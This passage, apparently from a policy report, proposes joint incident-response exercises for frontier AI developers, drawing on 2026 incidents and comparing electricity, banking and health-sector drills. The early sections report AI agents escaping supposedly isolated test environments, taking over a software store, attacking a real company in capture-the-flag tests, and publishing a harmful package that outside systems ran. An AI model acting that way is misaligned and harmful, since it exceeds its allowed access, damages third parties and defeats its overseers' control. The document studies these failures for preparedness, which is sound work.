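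The case also differs from the usual exercise, in which a company has the incident and governments hear about it. Here a government body was the operator, and it had to notify two foreign AI companies, a foreign website and private citizens. AISI's announcement does not mention telling any other government.

### One contractor and four developers

Irregular builds mock networks in which a model has to find hidden data, a format known as "capture the flag". In some of these, the models had an internet connection they were not supposed to have. One fictional target shared its name with a real company, and some models went after the real company.

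*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the four developers in late July and that they then disclosed separately over seven weeks. The companies' own pages support most of this account, but Anthropic warned Irregular rather than the reverse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's public notice of 21 July prompted the company to search its records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, found the three cases, and on 27 July notified Irregular and the three organisations concerned, though it could reach only two of them at first. Neither of those two had noticed anything, although the earliest cases dated from April.

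Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. That is quick for a small firm whose customers compete with one another and presumably expect it to keep their tests confidential. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026) reports that Google also heard from Irregular in late July. The only evidence about Meta is a general statement by Irregular's spokesperson, quoted in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), that all relevant labs heard in late July.

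The chain began with a public announcement. After OpenAI published, Anthropic searched its own records and told Irregular what it found, and Irregular told OpenAI that it had a second problem. If OpenAI had shared its alarm of 27 June privately with its competitors, Anthropic might have started looking almost four weeks earlier. Nobody can be sure of that, because the alarm concerned OpenAI's own network and its significance was not obvious. But Anthropic's check of its records was simple, and any developer could have done the same at any time.

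Three of the four developers spoke within about a week of one another, and only Google took the full seven weeks. Anthropic published on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August. Meta followed in the same week, as Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune, and blamed the same contractor for the connection, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google confirmed its three cases only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, Google told the Guardian that it had seen no need for a public notice because its model had not damaged the three companies, and that it had made sure they knew.

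Google's position is defensible as far as the victims go, since they most need to know, but it is weaker for everyone else. In its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, Irregular explained that it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly. A reader would have taken the list of customers to be complete, when Google had known for weeks that it was not. Earlier that month, Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular may have felt bound to withhold Google's name, but it could have agreed with its customers beforehand on how to answer that question without naming a client or leaving a false impression.

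The parties don't agree on how many incidents there were. Irregular describes a single issue in one test scenario, while Anthropic writes that each of its three cases involved a different scenario. In one, a Claude model published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, and the difference matters for response because a tester that fixes one faulty setting may still have half a dozen victims to notify.

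According to Irregular, models from several customers targeted the same real company, the one with the unlucky name. That company could have received separate notices from several developers about what must have looked from inside like one long attack. It would have needed a single list of what the intruders had copied and which passwords to change, and only Irregular could have compiled it.

Little is publicly known about what governments were told. According to The Record, by mid-August neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators. In response to the incidents, Irregular wants clearer ways to coordinate across organisations and rules, agreed in advance, for sharing evidence such as model transcripts. This comes close to asking for a joint exercise. OpenAI promised in August to set clearer procedures for reporting and escalating incidents in outside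 tests, and to bring together national AI institutes, independent testers and other labs.

### The outside investigators

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine what OpenAI's agents had done. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. It is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

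OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could strike out non-public information, though METR was free to describe these terms. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own handling of the incident, so the record of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes largely from OpenAI's own account. That account includes some unflattering details, such as the decision of 27 June, and Hugging Face could easily contradict what it says about Hugging Face's replies on 20 July if it were wrong.

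METR says it also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. It writes that this worry influenced some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. The organisers of an exercise would face the same temptation to soften their after-action report, and would do well to agree beforehand on who may cut what from it.

Anthropic and AISI both announced plans for METR reviews as well. Even if each review needed only three people, that is a lot of work for one organisation in a single summer, and in a larger emergency several developers might need the same investigators at the same time. That alone would be a good reason to invite METR to an exercise, where developers could agree in advance on access, confidentiality and whose review comes first.

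### The ten practices of October

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) on 16 October, four weeks after Google's confirmation. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages that follow the course of an incident. ExecutiveGov reports that members of NIST's Task Group 8 commented on the practices before publication.

| Stage | What organisations should do |
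|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Check containment before agents restart |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public |

The agencies' term "control incident" covers more than hacking. An agent that made unauthorised payments would qualify, for example. An incident can also count without harming any outside party. The agencies' threshold for a near-miss is a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

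By these definitions, OpenAI had a control incident by 5 July at the latest, when its responders found that agents had taken over the software store, although there was no outside victim yet. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies now ask organisations to share such events with CAISSI and the National Security Agency's centre for this work, in addition to any legally required reports. They also ask that tests start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. On 7 July, that would have meant explaining the agents' messages to the people who had not grasped their significance.

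The Irregular cases are harder to classify. The models were instructed to attack a company and told that they were offline, and some of them attacked a real company with the name they had been given. Anthropic regards its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The definition still seems to cover them, since the agencies give exploiting a human mistake in the set-up as an example. But a company that preferred not to report could argue otherwise, and players in an exercise should expect one of them to try. Practice 2.1 asks each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and the agencies leave further work on scoring for later, so two companies might rate the same event very differently.

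In Practice 2.2, the agencies ask organisations to run drills and simulations covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. They don't specify who should take part, so a developer could meet the wording with a private drill, even though the agencies' reporting stage depends on affected parties and officials. In Practice 2.3, they ask for a channel through which outsiders can report an agent's behaviour. The open-source volunteer had no such channel, although one helps only if the person can work out which organisation to contact.

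The agencies recommend sharing details with the public as early as feasible where appropriate, which allows both Google's choice and Anthropic's. The government bodies listed as recipients in the practices are American, so a developer whose agent had reached a British university would have to decide for itself whom to tell in the British government.

### What an exercise could rehearse

The slow or missing hand-offs of the summer translate fairly directly into tasks for players:

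- Duty staff receive the alarm of 27 June, with as little context as the real staff had, and decide whether to stop a valuable test and whom to wake.
- A victim and a developer each hold half of the evidence, and a facilitator times how long they take to compare server names and account names.
- Every developer at the table gets a request to search its logs for somebody else's intruder, and has to answer within a few hours, lawyers included.
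- A tester finds that two companies' models have misbehaved and must decide when to call them, before it knows which model did what.
- A contractor hears of a fault from one customer and warns the others without revealing whose test exposed it.
- One small company has suffered at the hands of several developers' agents. The developers agree on a single caller, a single list of stolen data, and what to do if nobody answers the telephone.
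- A volunteer with no idea what an evaluation is tries to report an agent and gets passed from one organisation to the next.
- The players settle who informs which government, and then discover that a government institute is running the agents.
- Several companies draft public notices about the same event, agree on a count of incidents, and issue a correction the following day.
- Investigators from outside ask for transcripts that belong to one company and mention another's systems.

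Most of these could be rehearsed in a tabletop exercise. Finding every running copy of a model, as OpenAI had to do between 20 and 29 July, would need a functional exercise on the company's own computers.

Other failures were technical, and better communication would not have fixed them. OpenAI's isolation depended on software with undiscovered flaws. Irregular's test environment had a working internet connection, and its engineers had not noticed that a real company had the same name as their invented one. AISI had no real-time monitoring of its agents. Both OpenAI and AISI gave agents tasks that were impossible or seemed so, which appears to have pushed them towards forbidden routes. The number of runs made such incidents harder to spot. Irregular estimates that they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Fixing these problems requires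 better engineering and better logs, and a developer would be making a mistake if it spent its budget on exercises instead.

The misunderstanding between Irregular and its customers falls somewhere in between. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines gave them access, and a source told Axios that the labs and the contractor had not fully agreed on how the tests should run. An incident exercise in August would have been too late to help, but an hour spent going through the set-up together in March, with someone asking who had checked the connection, might well have caught the misunderstanding.

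## How do electricity companies and banks rehearse together?

The companies and agencies that handled the incidents of July 2026 apparently had no joint exercise to draw on. The North American electricity industry and the US securities industry each held their first large joint exercise in November 2011 and have repeated it every two years since. Participation is voluntary. Banks also take part in smaller, more secretive exercises with the US Treasury, British banks rehearse with the Bank of England, and CISA runs an exercise that mixes industries. AI developers could borrow much from these exercises, though some of what makes them work has no counterpart in AI.

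### GridEx

GridEx is the North American electricity industry's exercise. The industry's information sharing and analysis centre, the E-ISAC, organises it and also helps firms exchange warnings about threats. The E-ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces compulsory standards for the grid. NERC keeps the E-ISAC separate from its enforcement staff so that a utility can discuss a weakness with its peers without giving its regulator evidence of it.

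For two days, hundreds of organisations work through the same storyline at once, each using its own emergency plans, in a format the organisers call distributed play. They work from a master list of scripted events, called injects, which planners can adapt to their own networks. One control room might learn that drones have damaged a transformer station. A neighbouring utility might see only that the power it normally imports has dropped, and its staff would have to ring the first utility to find out why. Executives then hold a separate tabletop exercise on decisions that no single utility can make.

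GridEx VIII took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop exercise on the 20th, according to the American Public Power Association. The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. SecurityWeek reported that more than 370 organisations took part, up from just over 250 in 2023. The Edison Electric Institute's *GridEx V Exercise* (2019) counted more than 425 organisations and 6,500 people, though NERC later put the number of people at 7,000. Unless the organisers changed how they count, attendance fell steeply at some point after 2019 and has only partly recovered.

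Much of the recovery came from making GridEx easier to join. *GridEx VIII*, an article by Graham, the security and compliance chief of a power cooperative in North Dakota, reports that the number of small and medium-sized utilities taking part rose by 70 per cent. The E-ISAC now offers "GridEx-in-a-Box", which has two short scenarios, a physical attack and a cyberattack. A small team picks the ready-made injects that suit its systems. For utilities with even less time, there is a slide deck with notes for a facilitator. Utilities can use either one long after the main event.

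A version of this kit might suit AI better than the main exercise. Most of the outside organizations that AI agents reached in 2026 were not frontier developers, and few could spare planners for a two-day exercise. They might well spend an hour on a prepared scenario in which a stranger's AI agent appears in their systems.

The exercises also let utilities raise problems with the government together. In the 2025 storyline, drones targeted a transformer station and a switchyard at a nuclear power station. According to Utility Dive, players found that companies may watch drones near their sites, but US aviation rules treat a drone as an aircraft, so a company can deal with one only once it is safely on the ground. Players also found that government agencies gave differing advice on which detection equipment is lawful. In its report, NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to identify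 technology that utilities may legally use and to explain what help utilities could expect.

The electricity industry was already lobbying for wider powers against drones, so GridEx probably gave it a better example to support that request. Still, an exercise is a good way to find out that no participant is allowed to take an obvious step. AI developers could easily find the same problem. If a developer's agent is running on a university's computers, the developer's engineers may know exactly how to stop it but have no right to log in.

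### Credit towards compulsory tests

American utilities must test their plans for cyber incidents at least once every 15 calendar months under the CIP-008 standard, whether or not they join GridEx. Kitchens quotes the standard's wording in *Cyber Security Incident Response Testing*, a presentation from the body that monitors compliance in Texas. A utility can meet the requirement by responding to a real reportable incident or by holding a paper drill, tabletop exercise or operational exercise about one.

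GridEx fits that wording, and Graham tells other utilities that taking part can help them meet it. He was giving his own view, in a newsletter whose publisher describes its guidance as non-binding, but the text of the rule supports him. The utility has to play a reportable cyber incident, so a team that picked only the drone attack would not have tested the right plan. GridEx is also too infrequent to meet this rule by itself. A utility that counted GridEx VIII as its test in November 2025 must test again by February 2027, nine months before GridEx IX would start on the usual calendar. It therefore needs another exercise in between, and the boxed version would do. A second standard, CIP-003, covers less critical systems and allows 36 months between tests, so a utility that attends every GridEx can satisfy it without an extra test.

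Compulsory testing gives electricity companies a practical reason to join GridEx, which is voluntary. A compliance manager has to book the staff and write up the results anyway, and GridEx provides the scenario and brings together neighbouring companies and officials who would be hard to assemble for a private test.

No US federal rule requires frontier developers to run drills. The October practices only recommend them, so a joint exercise cannot count towards a legal requirement. The agencies could create a weaker incentive without new law by stating that a joint exercise meets the practice on drills. A developer could then cite its attendance if a court or a customer asked how it had prepared. A government that did make drills compulsory could copy the electricity rule, which requires periodic tests and lets the company choose their form.

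### Quantum Dawn

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security started helping financial firms prepare for events that could stop the markets. In 2011 it led the first Quantum Dawn, the securities industry's exercise. The department then asked SIFMA, the trade association for American broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, to take over because it saw the value of the industry running its own programme, according to SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn Cybersecurity Exercises*.

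The first two exercises dealt with attacks that disrupted share trading and clearing, which is working out who owes what to whom after a trade. In 2015, players first faced trouble inside their own firms, then attacks on several exchanges, and finally a clearing house that could not complete its overnight settlement. More than 650 people from over 80 institutions and agencies took part, according to SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise*. In 2017, SIFMA added a day on a "cyber range", a mock network where security staff use real tools to fight off an attack. The 2019 exercise was the first global one, and the 2021 exercise was about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

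The 2023 exercise, Quantum Dawn VII, simulated the loss of a fictional cloud-hosted supplier that the whole industry used to trade US government debt. Protiviti's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VII After-Action Report* reports that more than 1,000 people took part, from over 170 financial institutions in more than 20 countries. The 2025 exercise had about as many people but only a little over 100 institutions.

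SIFMA (2026), an after-action report written with the consulting firm Protiviti, describes that exercise, Quantum Dawn VIII, which ran from 4 to 6 November 2025. In the scenario, a hurricane floods data centres in New Jersey and keeps staff from their offices, and then somebody cuts a major communications cable under the Atlantic. Ransomware hits ACME Clearing, an invented clearing house, which disconnects itself to protect others. The Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation (DTCC), the real company at the centre of American settlement, also cuts its connection to ACME. Finally, a foreign state claims responsibility on social media for the cable cut and the ransomware, and new malicious software appears.

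The organisers made these events overlap so that players would run short of the same people and equipment. An engineer restarting a generator in New Jersey, for example, cannot also collect evidence from infected machines. SIFMA believes these overlaps exposed dependencies that single-event drills often miss, which seems likely.

In SIFMA's live polls, nearly two-thirds of participants said they were highly confident in their organisation's ability to handle overlapping crises. This is weak evidence of readiness because it is a prediction by the people responsible for being ready. The answers to factual questions are more useful. Only 35 per cent reported that their essential staff had the passes needed to enter a closed-off area, and the scheme that issues many of those passes is being shut down.

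The most transferable finding is that when a company that banks connect to is infected, disconnecting from it is fairly easy, but deciding when to reconnect is harder. Some days later the company announces that it is clean and wants its business back, but each bank wants proof that the malware is gone. If a hundred banks each ask for different proof, the company's engineers will spend the week responding. SIFMA and DTCC have protocols for disconnecting and reconnecting, and SIFMA wants more firms to adopt and practise them.

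A cloud provider that has cut off an AI developer's runaway agent will face much the same decision. It may want to see the results of the containment check that the October practices recommend, but there seems to be no standard for what the developer should show the provider. Two companies could write a first draft of one in an afternoon tabletop exercise.

SIFMA's six next steps are less impressive than the scenario. They include "sponsoring exercises" and encouraging firms to use the reconnection protocols. None has a deadline or a named person responsible, though the US government's exercise manual would require both. Another step is to build or maintain a global directory of contacts. SIFMA still lists this task after fourteen years of exercises, so a contact directory is a reasonable place for AI developers to start.

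### Hamilton and the Treasury

The Hamilton exercises are one-day tabletops for American financial firms, and far less is known about them. Accounts differ even on who leads them. A Treasury official told FedScoop that the Treasury led the series (*Bank regulators briefed on Treasury-led cyber drill*). Compliance Week's *Financial firms collaborate to defend against cyber threats* says the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, the body through which the industry deals with government on security, led the exercises in coordination with the Treasury. The two bodies may well have shared the work differently over the years.

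FedScoop covered an exercise on whether a cyberattack could bring down the banking system. An official confirmed that Treasury had briefed regulators on the results but declined to say much else. A later tabletop dealt with an employee who steals sensitive data. It lasted four hours, and the Treasury sponsored it with FS-ISAC, the financial industry's information-sharing centre, according to FS-ISAC's *Hamilton Series 23*. Another exercise covered what banks and public affairs offices should tell the public.

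In May 2022 the Treasury gathered executives from several top banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley. *Wall Street Banks Quietly Test Cyber Defenses at Treasury's Direction* (2022), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, describes an exercise with five threat levels, from minor attacks to an onslaught on several banks and the main payment systems at once. The executives practised how they would reach one another at each level. This structure is worth copying because participants have to decide together when a call becomes necessary. An AI developer might not need to call a rival about one agent's mistake inside a test network, but it should know at which point it does need to call.

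The Treasury had reason to hurry because, by the end of 2021, its officials had worked out how severe the first sanctions on Russia would be if it invaded Ukraine, and they expected cyberattacks in return. The department also declassified more intelligence for financial executives and extended security clearances to more bank staff. Todd Conklin, then a Treasury counsellor, told Bloomberg that ordering banks to raise their defences without extra support and intelligence "isn't that helpful".

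### Waking Shark and SIMEX

In Britain, the central bank plays the central role in these exercises. Waking Shark 2, in 2013, brought together 220 people from 20 institutions, including infrastructure providers and government agencies, to spend a day responding to a simulated sustained cyberattack. ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response* reports that the main recommendation was for one organisation to oversee the banks' communications during an attack. The participating firms had talked to one another to some extent, but nobody was in charge of what the industry should say.

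Two years later the Bank of England set up the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which the financial authorities, the trade body UK Finance and firms plan together. CMORG commissioned an exercise on 9 November 2018, and the Bank published the exercise's main findings the following September. According to Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019), the exercise showed that the industry had carried out the recommendations of the previous one. The organisers were assessing their own work and published only high-level findings, but they did check whether the earlier lessons had been acted on and reported the result publicly, which organisers seldom do.

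SIMEX, the current series, grew out of the same group. SIMEX 22 ran for two days with 50 regulated firms, according to QA Financial's *UK market organises major op resilience exercise*. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a simulated infrastructure failure that forces the whole financial sector to shut down and restart. No firm could plan a restart alone, because a bank that reopened by itself would have nobody to exchange payments with. The exercise tested the Sector Response Framework, CMORG's agreed method for handling industry-wide incidents.

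British regulators require live attacks on banks' actual systems to find out how well each bank defends itself. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts this requirement with the American focus on tabletop exercises. It makes sense for AI developers, too, to test their defences with live attacks and practise coordination in tabletop exercises. A skilled tester might have found the way out of OpenAI's supposedly isolated environment before its agents did. Executives in a tabletop exercise would not have found it, but they might have worked out who should contact Hugging Face.

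### Cyber Storm

CISA's Cyber Storm series is open to many industries at once. FS-ISAC's *Exercises* describes Cyber Storm as an operations-based exercise in which companies and agencies discover and respond to a major cyber incident affecting American infrastructure. The four-day national exercise in March 2022 was part of the series.

Cyber Storm's main attraction for AI is that it already brings together strangers from different industries. GridEx is mostly about utilities, but an AI agent that escapes could end up on the computers of a hospital, a software company or a university. Cyber Storm's weakness is that it has so many players that the organisers can give each group only a share of the storyline, and a dispute between two AI developers over whose agent did what might never reach the main plot.

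Banks take part in Cyber Storm and GridEx, and FS-ISAC also offers a "Tri-Sector" exercise, which tests a playbook that the finance, energy and telecommunications industries wrote together. AI developers might do the same with two partners they depend on heavily, such as cloud providers and the sites that host open-source software.

### How competitors avoid exposing one another

A bank has good reason not to let a rival watch its security team make mistakes. The organisers deal with this mainly by controlling what each player can see.

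FS-ISAC's most private format is a discussion exercise called CAPS. Each bank's team meets on its own premises or by video and spends three to six hours working through an attack on a fictional institution, answering questions about what the team would do. Afterwards the bank receives other firms' answers with the names removed. It might learn, for example, that most of its peers would have shut down online banking an hour earlier. FS-ISAC restricts its exercises to members and can turn an applicant away.

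GridEx's distributed play works similarly, since a utility can rehearse a power cut in its own control room without other utilities watching. Cooperation is also easier among utilities than among banks, because many utilities serve separate territories and do not compete for the same customers. Quantum Dawn uses an invented clearing house, ACME Clearing, as the victim so that no real one is embarrassed, and its polls show only percentages. SIFMA also labels its report TLP: White, which means anyone may pass it on, so the organisers had to leave out whatever they considered sensitive.

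In some exercises, participants know who the others are. In the Treasury's 2022 exercise, executives of rival banks had to deal with one another directly, and the meeting was kept small and closed to protect them. According to Insurance Journal, the banks shared information there that they would once have guarded closely. The event itself did not stay secret, and the press found out who had attended after about a month.

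### What came out of the exercises

A joint exercise should produce more than a report. The best-documented example of such a result is Sheltered Harbor, a scheme that American banks announced in November 2016. Participating institutions made a nightly copy of their customers' essential account data in a common format and kept it encrypted in a separate "data vault". If an attack destroyed a bank's systems and the bank could not recover in time, another institution or a service provider could use the copy to give customers access to their accounts.

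Agreeing on the common format beforehand was the part that no bank could do alone. Suppose a regional bank loses all its records on a Friday, and its customers need to pay rent on Monday. A larger competitor has the staff and machines to help, but if the copy of those records is in the regional bank's own format, the competitor's engineers could spend the weekend just trying to read it.

The evidence linking Sheltered Harbor to the exercises is fairly strong. Compliance Week states that the industry created it from the lessons of the Hamilton series. Kenneth Bentsen, SIFMA's chief executive, gave the same account to the Wall Street Journal, as PYMNTS reported, saying that the exercises had helped the industry to see where it could improve its recovery. Bentsen represented an industry that wanted credit for acting voluntarily, but his claim fits the timing. When the scheme began, its participants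 already held almost 60 per cent of American retail banking and brokerage accounts, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2016). FS-ISAC later ran tabletop exercises to test Sheltered Harbor's own procedures.

The organisation did not last. According to FS-ISAC's *Sheltered Harbor*, its board has approved winding it down after ten years and is transferring the main assets to FS-ISAC, whose members will have access to the specification. There seems to be no public case of a bank having to fall back on a vault. That doesn't make the scheme a failure, since nobody buys a fire extinguisher in the hope of using it, but it does mean that the most tangible product of the Hamilton exercises never faced a public test. (Whether rehearsals improve the response to real incidents is a harder question, and needs better evidence than this.)

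The electricity industry's Cyber Mutual Assistance programme is harder to credit to an exercise. Under it, utilities agree to lend one another security staff and equipment in a cyber emergency, much as they have long lent repair crews after storms. The industry's coordinating council set it up in 2016, the year after GridEx III. But in December 2015, a month after that exercise, hackers cut power to around 225,000 customers in Ukraine. That attack may also have prompted American utilities to act, so it is hard to say how much the exercise contributed.

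AI developers could use both ideas. So much of the outside review in summer 2026 fell to METR that an agreement to lend experienced log readers would help, although a developer would hesitate to let a rival's staff read its transcripts. A common format for records of agents' activity would be easier to accept, because a company would disclose nothing until it chose to share a file. It would also have saved time when Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare server names.

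### The regimes compared

Organisers publish little about fees. FS-ISAC discounts some exercises for its members, offers some drills free, and lists an invitation-only series at the Treasury. For most participants in these exercises, the main burden is probably taking staff away from their other work.

| | GridEx | Quantum Dawn | Hamilton | Waking Shark, SIMEX | Cyber Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
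| Convener | E-ISAC, part of NERC | SIFMA, a trade body | US Treasury, with FS-ISAC and the industry's council | Bank of England and other authorities, with industry | CISA |
| Players | 370+ organisations in 2025 | About 1,000 people from 100+ institutions in 2025 | Financial firms and officials | 20 institutions in 2013; 50 firms in 2022 | Companies and agencies from many industries |
| Cost to join | Staff time; ready-made kit for small utilities | Staff time over three days | Staff time; FS-ISAC membership for some sessions | Staff time | Staff time over several days |
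| Secrecy | Each organisation plays on its own plans | Invented victim, pooled poll answers | Closed sessions, few details released | General findings only | Public report keeps to general lessons |
| Published output | Lessons-learned report | After-action report | Almost nothing | Short findings or a news release | After-action report |
| Link to regulation | Can count towards compulsory tests | Regulators take part | Regulators receive a briefing | Regulators help to run it; live attack tests are separate and compulsory | No direct link |

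### Would the same methods work for frontier AI?

The most obvious difference between banks and frontier AI developers is how many there are. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan* (2025) describes an industry of thousands of firms, and FS-ISAC alone represents about 4,600 American institutions, while the Frontier Model Forum has six members. Removing names from poll answers hides the identities of a hundred banks well, but hides almost nothing when there are only six developers. If a poll showed that one of the six could not find every running copy of its model within a day, the other five would try to guess which one, and anyone who had read OpenAI's account of July would already have a likely candidate in mind.

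Having few participants also helps. Six companies can meet around one table and keep one another's duty phone numbers on a single page, which is impractical for the hundred institutions in Quantum Dawn. In 2016, for example, the eight largest American banks formed what is now the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk to watch over the systems they all depend on. It has since admitted exchanges, clearing houses and several big energy companies, and a Treasury official co-chairs its risk committee. For a handful of AI developers, that centre and the Treasury's closed session of 2022 are probably better models than GridEx, whose methods depend on having many participants.

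The AI companies also lack the banks' long experience with regulators. Examiners from several agencies, such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, already know a good deal about a large American bank's weak points, so an official who watches it stumble in a tabletop exercise may learn little. A frontier developer that stumbles in front of officials could be showing them a weakness for the first time. It would also be unsure how they might use that information, whereas the banks can look back on years of exercises.

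The sharing centres also took a long time to build. FS-ISAC had been running for more than a decade before the first Quantum Dawn, and the industry's coordinating council dates from 2002. FS-ISAC treats a member's duty to notify authorities of an incident as separate from the intelligence that members exchange, so a bank can warn its peers without that counting as formal notice. The Forum's sharing agreement came after CISA's two tabletops, so a sharing centre is evidently not a precondition for a first exercise, though one is probably needed to sustain a series through eight exercises.

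The Treasury worries that banks rely on the same few cloud providers and the same software. AI developers also rely on shared providers and software, and in 2026 four of them used the same testing contractor. But banks and utilities depend on one another much more directly than AI developers do. A bank that cannot pay its debts leaves other banks short of money the next day, and a fault in one utility's network can black out its neighbour. If an AI developer's service stops, by contrast, its rivals may gain customers. Developers therefore have a weaker and less immediate motive to help a competitor in trouble, and it comes mostly from shared suppliers, shared flaws and the damage that one company's incident does to the reputation of all.

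The scenarios would need the most rewriting. In GridEx and Quantum Dawn, the trouble comes from a hostile state, a criminal or the weather, so no bank or utility has to admit that it caused the harm. An AI control incident begins with the developer's own product. The closest financial exercise is the Hamilton tabletop on insider threats, in which the thief is a bank employee. An AI agent with valid passwords resembles that employee, and the company has to ask itself awkward questions about supervision before it calls anyone. Organisers who want to adapt a financial scenario should probably start with that one.

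Finally, these programmes change slowly. Quantum Dawn took eight years to go global and twelve to build a storyline around a failed cloud supplier. That pace is tolerable in finance, where a clearing house does roughly the same job from one exercise to the next. AI agents capable of breaking into a company's production systems went from a laboratory concern to a real incident much faster, and a scenario written for an exercise held every two years would be out of date before most of the players saw it. Electricity companies partly solve this problem by practising with the E-ISAC's boxed scenarios between the big events. AI developers would need to rely mainly on small exercises, with a short tabletop every few months and a large exercise only when they had learned enough from the small ones to fill it.

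## Do exercises improve the response to a real incident?

Electricity companies and banks have run joint exercises for fifteen years, but they seem to have published little evidence that anyone handled a real emergency better as a result. Hospitals and health agencies are easier to study because they have to run exercises regularly, and a real disaster sometimes follows. England's health service, for example, requires each hospital to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years. The research suggests that exercises teach people the plan, introduce them to one another and can improve a response that comes soon afterwards. It also suggests that organisations often don't fix the weaknesses they discover.

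### What the studies measure

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, judge exercises by four levels borrowed from education research. From lowest to highest, these are whether participants liked the exercise, whether they learned anything, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the organisation got better results. Many studies cover the first two levels, but few cover the last two, because major disasters are rare and nobody knows in advance which exercise to study.

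Elena Skryabina led a 2017 review that collected 86 studies of health emergency exercises. In 2020, she and her colleagues could still cite only three studies of how exercises had affected a real response: one on community clinics, one on a hospital group in a hurricane, and one on the doctors who treated victims of the 2015 Paris attacks. They considered all three descriptive and lacking in rigour.

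The evidence has not improved much since. For *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) searched four databases up to June 2024, re-examined the 86 earlier studies and kept fifteen. They were studying what makes an exercise work well and excluded papers that reported only outcomes, so the fifteen are not all the evidence, but they give a fair idea of how people study exercises. Ten describe a single exercise. In at least six, the evaluators had also designed the exercise. Most rely on participant questionnaires, and only one seems to have questioned participants again months later. Only six gave enough detail to pass more than half of the reviewers' quality checks. Chambers and colleagues call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an "underdeveloped area of research".

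Other reviews give a similar picture. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* identified 123 papers that looked relevant, ten of which reported an evaluation of a health exercise. Ghanawi's *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* summarises a review of 29 articles. That review judged exercises an excellent tool but also asked for more rigorous evaluation, so its favourable judgement may not have been well supported.

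*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports typical results from a tabletop exercise that four countries tried. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of participants agreed that they were now better prepared for a health emergency, but people who have just spent a day with helpful colleagues are likely to say so whether or not it is true. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, on programmes in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, includes evidence about a real emergency. Countries that had exercised together said that it had improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic, though this was their own judgement. Participants in the same programmes gave the exercises their lowest marks for identifying important gaps, which is one of the main reasons for holding them.

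### Manchester, 2017

The best study of a real response concerns the Manchester Arena bombing. On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber attacked a crowd leaving a concert, killing 22 people and leaving another 116 needing hospital treatment. About two months earlier, the region's health services had held two exercises a week apart.

Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders, who discussed how to handle some 400 imaginary casualties. Exercise Socrates ran in real time, with ambulance and hospital staff dealing with 187 casualties from a simulated attack on Manchester airport by a suicide bomber and gunmen. Both exercises tested a new plan that fixed in advance how many casualties of each kind every hospital would take.

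The plan was still in development on the night of the bombing, but the health services decided to use it. One person told Skryabina and colleagues that nobody would have made that decision without the confidence they had gained from the Socrates exercise. Because the plan was in use, ambulance controllers did not have to call hospitals to ask who had room. Another interviewee said "the hospitals just knew they were going to take ten patients". Staff also described smaller changes, such as fixing a problem with blood supplies that the exercise had exposed. One clinician kept operating theatre space free for head injuries, having learned at Socrates why it mattered.

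The survey results are less impressive. Skryabina and colleagues collected 86 responses, 79 from people who had responded in Manchester and 7 from responders to two attacks in London. Thirty-six respondents had taken part in a recent exercise and fifty had not. The table gives some of their answers, and higher scores mean better ratings.

| Question | Had exercised | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| How well did your own training prepare you? | 3.61 | 3.06 |
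| How effective was your own response? | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| How good were your organisation's command and coordination? | 4.33 | 4.30 |
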